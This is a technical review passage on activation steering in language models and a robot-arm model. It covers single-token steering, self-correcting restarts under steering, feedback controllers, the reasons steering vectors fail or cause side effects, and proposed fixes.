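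Ordinary steering vectors can also work when applied only briefly. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. Across four models and five tasks, this brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general ability. On maths problems, it changed how a model formatted its final answer, long after the steering had ended. Steering every token still gave more control in some cases. They tried only four additive strengths (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10), so finer tuning might have narrowed the gap.

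Steering a single token usually takes a stronger push to match the effect of steering several. Zhu and Zhu show that if attention weights stay the same, the strength should be multiplied by the total attention on all the steered tokens, divided by the attention on the one token that is still steered. For example, if a later token gives weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 to three steered tokens, steering only the last of them requires twice the strength. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength given by this rule matched the attention output of full steering more closely than any other strength they tried. The rule doesn't predict which strength produces the best behaviour, because a closer match to full steering may also reproduce the damage it causes.

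They start from the observation that a written prompt, too, influences later tokens only through attention. They prove that changing one token's activation can reproduce the effect of an added prompt token on one attention head if the other activations stay fixed. The match gets harder to maintain as the number of tokens grows. According to Zhu and Zhu, *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a steering method on a similar connection, with interventions that follow a prompt's contributions to attention.

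Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether the effect lasts because of the model's internal state or because of the words it has already written. Berg and Kaiser's rereading test could separate the two. If an unsteered model continued in the same way after rereading the first few steered words, the text alone would be enough to sustain the effect.

### Restarting partway through an answer

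Text can also work against steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while boosting an unrelated feature at every token. They tuned each feature's strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off with a phrase like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and began again. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance, and count a response as resistance only if it restarts explicitly and its last attempt scores higher than its first.

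Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and 3.8% of all responses met the full definition. The rate was below 1% in the other four models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. No model restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. The larger model's higher rate may not be due to size alone, because McKenzie and colleagues steered it 41% of the way through its layers and the others between 48% and 62%, so a larger share of its layers came after the steering.

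To test whether the restarts depend on detecting the steering itself, they had the unsteered model continue the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered answers. This keeps the text but removes the steered cache.

| Condition | Responses that restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model continuing off-topic text | 7.0–13.5% | About 95% |
| Steered model on the same questions | 2–3% | About 50% |

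The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful. The difference in frequency is approximate because McKenzie and colleagues needed long off-topic answers for this test, which excluded questions where the steered model had restarted early.

Unlike the correction between adjacent layers, a restart happens over whole sentences, and the experimenter keeps adding the vector throughout. So a high restart rate is not evidence that later layers cancel the vector's effect.

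It is less clear why the model stays on topic after restarting. In another test, steered continuations scored 8.7 with no preceding answer text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as the corrected text. The model's own corrected text scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. The unexplained share is probably smaller than this suggests, because they selected the corrected texts from responses that had improved but applied no such filter to the other continuations.

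Better evidence for an internal contribution is that setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced restarts by a quarter, while zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce them. Instructing the model to stop and return to the topic after drifting had a much larger effect than removing the features, raising the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%.

### Feedback while a robot moves

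In robotics, steering changes the robot's movements, which in turn change the camera images the model receives. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests feedback over this longer loop. Its main experiments use OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns images and instructions into movements of a robot arm. The experimenters set ten motion-related neurons either to a constant (5, 10 or 20) or to the output of one of two controllers.

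One controller applies the PID law to the gap between the arm's height or speed and a target. Its gains are 4, 0.5 and 1, and its output is limited to between 0 and 20. The other is a policy trained by reinforcement learning separately for each task, with rewards for both the steered quantity and task success. It starts from the PID controller's outputs and can set each neuron to a different value.

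In one task, the robot had to put a mug in a microwave. Without steering, the arm stayed too low. Strong constant steering lifted it into the top of the microwave. The learned controller raised the arm and then steered less while the arm inserted the mug, and the task succeeded.

This example is more impressive than the overall results. The table averages four suites of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

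| Method | Height steering: average height | Height steering: success | Speed steering: average speed | Speed steering: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
| Constant 5 | 0.79 m | 70.8% | 14.4 cm/s | 71.6% |
| Constant 10 | 0.79 m | 71.3% | 14.1 cm/s | 57.9% |
| Constant 20 | 0.76 m | 27.4% | 12.3 cm/s | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 0.79 m | 71.0% | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
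| Learned controller | 0.79 m | 73.9% | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

Both controllers preserved task success, but they hardly changed the arm's height or speed, and a constant of 5 did about as well as the PID controller. The strongest constant lowered the average height in all four suites. Averages include periods when the arm is working near the table, so the paper also reports the total height above a threshold over each run. By that measure, PID raised the arm by less than 2%, and the learned controller did not raise it at all.

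A second set of simulated tasks, based on BridgeData V2, gives better evidence for feedback. Steering with a constant of 20 or with either controller raised the measure of height above a threshold from 39 to about 48. Success fell from 40% to 12.5% with the constant, but rose to 46% with PID and 47.6% with the learned controller. The comparison included no other constant, so a smaller one might have worked too. The learned controller's training also rewarded success directly, which could have improved its results even without better steering.

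These trials can't show whether feedback from layer to layer helps, because the controllers choose the steering strength between movements and don't correct it while the layers process an image. OpenVLA also computes each movement from the current observation alone, so no attention cache carries over from one movement to the next. The effects of earlier steering persist through the positions of the arm and the objects it has moved. The closest equivalent in language models is the controller by Eshraghi and colleagues, which also adjusts its steering over time but measures the model's activations instead of the outcome.

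## Errors that feedback cannot correct

A controller can hold its measured quantity exactly at the setpoint while the model's behaviour gets worse. Feedback can fix a push of the wrong strength but not one in the wrong direction. If the measurement also responds to features other than the intended one, feedback can add errors that a fixed vector would not make. Studies that score individual prompts show how often steering vectors fail and what predicts failure. Most of these studies steer a single layer with fixed vectors, so they are only indirect evidence about feedback controllers.

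### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set about one behaviour. For each question, they measured how increasing the steering strength changed the score of the answer showing the behaviour, relative to the other answer. In several sets, this relative score fell on almost half of the questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same for about a third of questions in 36 similar sets, ranging from 3% to 50% by set. They counted any fall, however small, so steering probably had almost no effect on some of these questions.

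A fixed vector raises the strength that a controller would measure on every prompt, but the behaviour went down on a third of the questions. Steering more strongly would probably have made those answers worse.

Some of the variation comes from a trivial feature of the questions. In many sets, the effect of steering depended on whether the desired answer was option A or B, or "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the examples used to make each vector, so a preference for one label should have cancelled out of the vector itself. The later layers apparently respond differently to the same vector depending on how the question presents its options.

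Braun and colleagues found that steering is more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples point in similar directions, and when the two groups overlap little along the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) combines these ideas in one ratio, the squared length of the difference in means divided by the variance within the groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked. In artificial data with a known feature direction, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference in means matched that direction. This suggests that poor directions cause many of the failures, although the evidence from real models is only correlational. Braun (2026) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer account of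 the 2025 results, that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours.

### Too little and too much strength

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1.4 million steered answers generated by three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A judge model labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered. Between 11% and 23% succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector, but these rates average over all steering strengths, including very weak and very strong ones. The strengths that worked varied widely between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

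Choosing the steering strength separately for each prompt helped. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the activations at the first few generated tokens, used it to rank the candidate strengths, and had the judge check up to 20 full answers. This found a successful answer about 98% as often as trying every strength, and clearly more often than using the strength that had worked best for the concept on other prompts. These figures are somewhat inflated, because a search that stops at the first approved answer also counts answers the judge approved by mistake. The classifier relied more on the direction in which steering had moved the activations than on how far it had moved them, so strength is only part of the problem.

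Steering too strongly can also reverse the effect of feedback. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found that the trait usually became more visible up to a moderate strength, then faded as the text lost coherence. If a controller measures the trait in the text and increases the strength whenever there is too little of it, each increase past the peak weakens the trait further, which makes the controller increase the strength again.

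In the same study, steered text scored 49.3 out of 100 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance. When a written instruction asked for the behaviour instead, the text scored about 88 for coherence and 79 to 82 for relevance. The steering averages appear to include steering strengths far above the best one, so well-tuned steering probably does less damage than they suggest. They also don't show how the damage varied between prompts.

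### Directions that detect but do not steer

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small Gemma model about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear classifier separated the two kinds of question perfectly from the model's activations. But when they steered along the difference in mean activations between the two kinds, the model refused less often and made up more answers. The direction that promoted refusal was about 93 degrees from the difference in means and 83 degrees from another direction that also detected invented things. Galeone and colleagues warn against using such angles to predict steerability, because they found similar angles for behaviours that are easy to steer.

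One reason for the mismatch is that a good detector gives little weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose two groups differ by (10, 1) on average, and that within each group the first entry has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The direction that best separates the groups is proportional to (0.1, 1), which lies almost entirely along the less variable second entry. A push of length 10 along the difference in means moves each entry by about one standard deviation. A push of the same length along the detector's direction moves the second entry by about ten standard deviations, far outside its normal range, and barely changes the first.

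Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between these two extremes in three models. They compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that no direction would do better just because it was applied more strongly. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was either the difference in means or closer to it than the best direction for detection was. This resembles the finding that the layers where noise changes activations most are often not those where restoring the activation corrects the answer.

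The best direction also depends on the context. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) computed the direction that most increased a concept's words in each of several contexts. For most of their models, the directions for the same concept in different contexts had cosine similarities below 0.2. A difference-in-means vector that was poorly aligned with the intended effect could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

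Even a well-aligned push does little if the concept's words have almost no probability in the context. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern when they steered models towards answering "unknown". Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied between samples, but by only 2 to 5 points where it repeated the same wrong answer.

### A direction 30 degrees off

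Suppose the first entry of an activation is the strength of the intended feature, and the second is the strength of an unrelated one, such as wordiness. The estimated direction for the intended feature is v = (0.87, 0.5), which is 30 degrees off. The controller measures the activation's projection on v and pushes along v until the projection is 5. This moves an activation from (0, 0) to (4.33, 2.5), so the intended feature is 13% short of its target and wordiness has risen by 2.5. A higher gain or an integral term would not correct either error, because the error the controller measures is already zero.

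The table compares this controller with a fixed push of 5 along v on other prompts.

| Starting activation | Controller's push | True feature, fixed push | True feature, controller | Wordiness, controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 1.5 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| (0, 6) | 2 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 7 |
| (0, 12) | −1 | 4.3 | −0.9 | 11.5 |
| (0, −6) | 8 | 4.3 | 6.9 | −2 |

The measured strength ends at exactly 5 in every row of the controller's results. Feedback helps on the first prompt, where the true feature was already strong. On the other three, the controller responds to wordiness as if it were the feature and does worse than the fixed push. On the third prompt, it pushes the true feature below zero.

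If the true feature and wordiness vary independently between prompts, the controller makes the true feature more consistent than the fixed push does only when wordiness varies less than about 2.2 times as much as the true feature. With an error of 10 degrees instead of 30, the limit is about 5.8 times.

Measuring the true feature but still pushing along v would move the first activation from (0, 0) to (5, 2.9). The intended feature would reach its target, but wordiness would rise even more than before, so even a perfect measurement cannot remove the side effects of pushing in the wrong direction.

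Side effects are common in real models. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and had a judge score 67 behaviours. Each vector changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, most commonly by shifting answers between elaborate and terse. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. Some effects were also asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Overlap between directions, as in the example, therefore explains only part of the side effects, and the later layers must account for much of the rest.

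### Large pushes and limits on them

A controller that must reach a fixed setpoint can require very large pushes. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt the shortest push along a classifier's direction that brings the classifier to a target probability. The length of the push is the gap in log-odds divided by the length of the classifier's weight vector. To move from log-odds of −3 to 2.2 (a probability of 90%), a classifier with weights of length 0.5 needs a push of 10.4, and one with weights of length 0.02 needs a push of 260. Training that penalises large weights therefore makes the required pushes longer, and the rule does not keep the activation within its normal range.

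The classifier's output is unreliable that far from its training examples. This may help explain why live controllers that reached very low toxicity sometimes produced repetitive text or, as with Activation-LQR on truthfulness, lowered MMLU accuracy. Safe-region guarantees have a similar weakness, because the learned boundary is also a proxy for harmful text.

The simplest remedy is to limit the size of the push. With a limit of 5, the prompt at (0, −6) ends with a true feature of 4.3 instead of 6.9, which is closer to the target even though the controller misses its setpoint. The limit does not help the prompt at (0, 12), because the controller's push there was small but in the wrong direction.

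A limit on steering strength can also leave the behaviour unexpressed. Subbiah and colleagues tuned vectors for 36 writing traits and looked for strengths that kept average coherence at 75 or more out of 100. Even at the best settings, some traits hardly appeared and others came with incoherent text. Llama had more unexpressed traits, while Qwen had more incoherent outputs. Shafran and Geva's results suggest that some traits stay unexpressed because gentle steering mostly raises the probability of words the model might have used anyway. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to words already among the model's most likely 2.5%.

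### Better directions and better measurements

A better direction improves steering, especially when the original direction came from a classifier. Shafran and Geva found the 128 directions in which small changes most affected the model's predictions, and trained classifiers that could use only those. Median steering scores rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The new directions often did no better than a difference in means, so the method mainly fixes a weakness of directions taken from classifiers.

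Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, improved the difference-in-means vector itself. They removed its components along the 15 directions in which the target behaviour responded most sharply to changes in the vector. These components made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, but the vector did better without them in all 25 tests on generated text. They also report that the removed components, used alone, steer 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way. That figure is hard to interpret because their formula compares two answers after steering without subtracting the model's original preference.

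The two methods seem to conflict. Shafran and Geva keep the most sensitive directions, while Azizi and colleagues remove them, even though the main term in both calculations is nearly the same matrix. Both choices could be right if the few most sensitive directions are erratic and the next hundred or so are useful, but neither paper tests this.

Measuring several features would completely solve the two-entry example, because a controller that also measured wordiness could subtract its contribution and push along the first entry alone. The evidence from language models is weaker and comes from fixed pushes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how models use their written reasoning, reports that steering along eight directions changed the behaviour in 14 of 57 examples of one type (24.6%), while no single direction changed more than 5%. This took a very strong push, and another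 type of example hardly responded, however many directions were used. Subbiah and colleagues found that combining more vectors weakened the traits they steered.

Measurements closer to the output can account for how later layers change the effect of steering. Ong and colleagues estimated how each steering direction would change over the next four or five layers, then applied classifiers for the other behaviours at the later layer. This correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. A controller could use this measurement instead of the projection at the steered layer, though they did not build such a controller.

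The robot controllers in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* measure the outcome directly but hardly changed it in the main tests, so accurate measurement is of little use if the available steering barely affects the outcome. For text, the search by Fan and colleagues is the best evidence that judging the output helps. It can reject an answer with any fault the judge can detect, but it has to generate several answers, and it will not find a good one if no steering strength works along the given direction.
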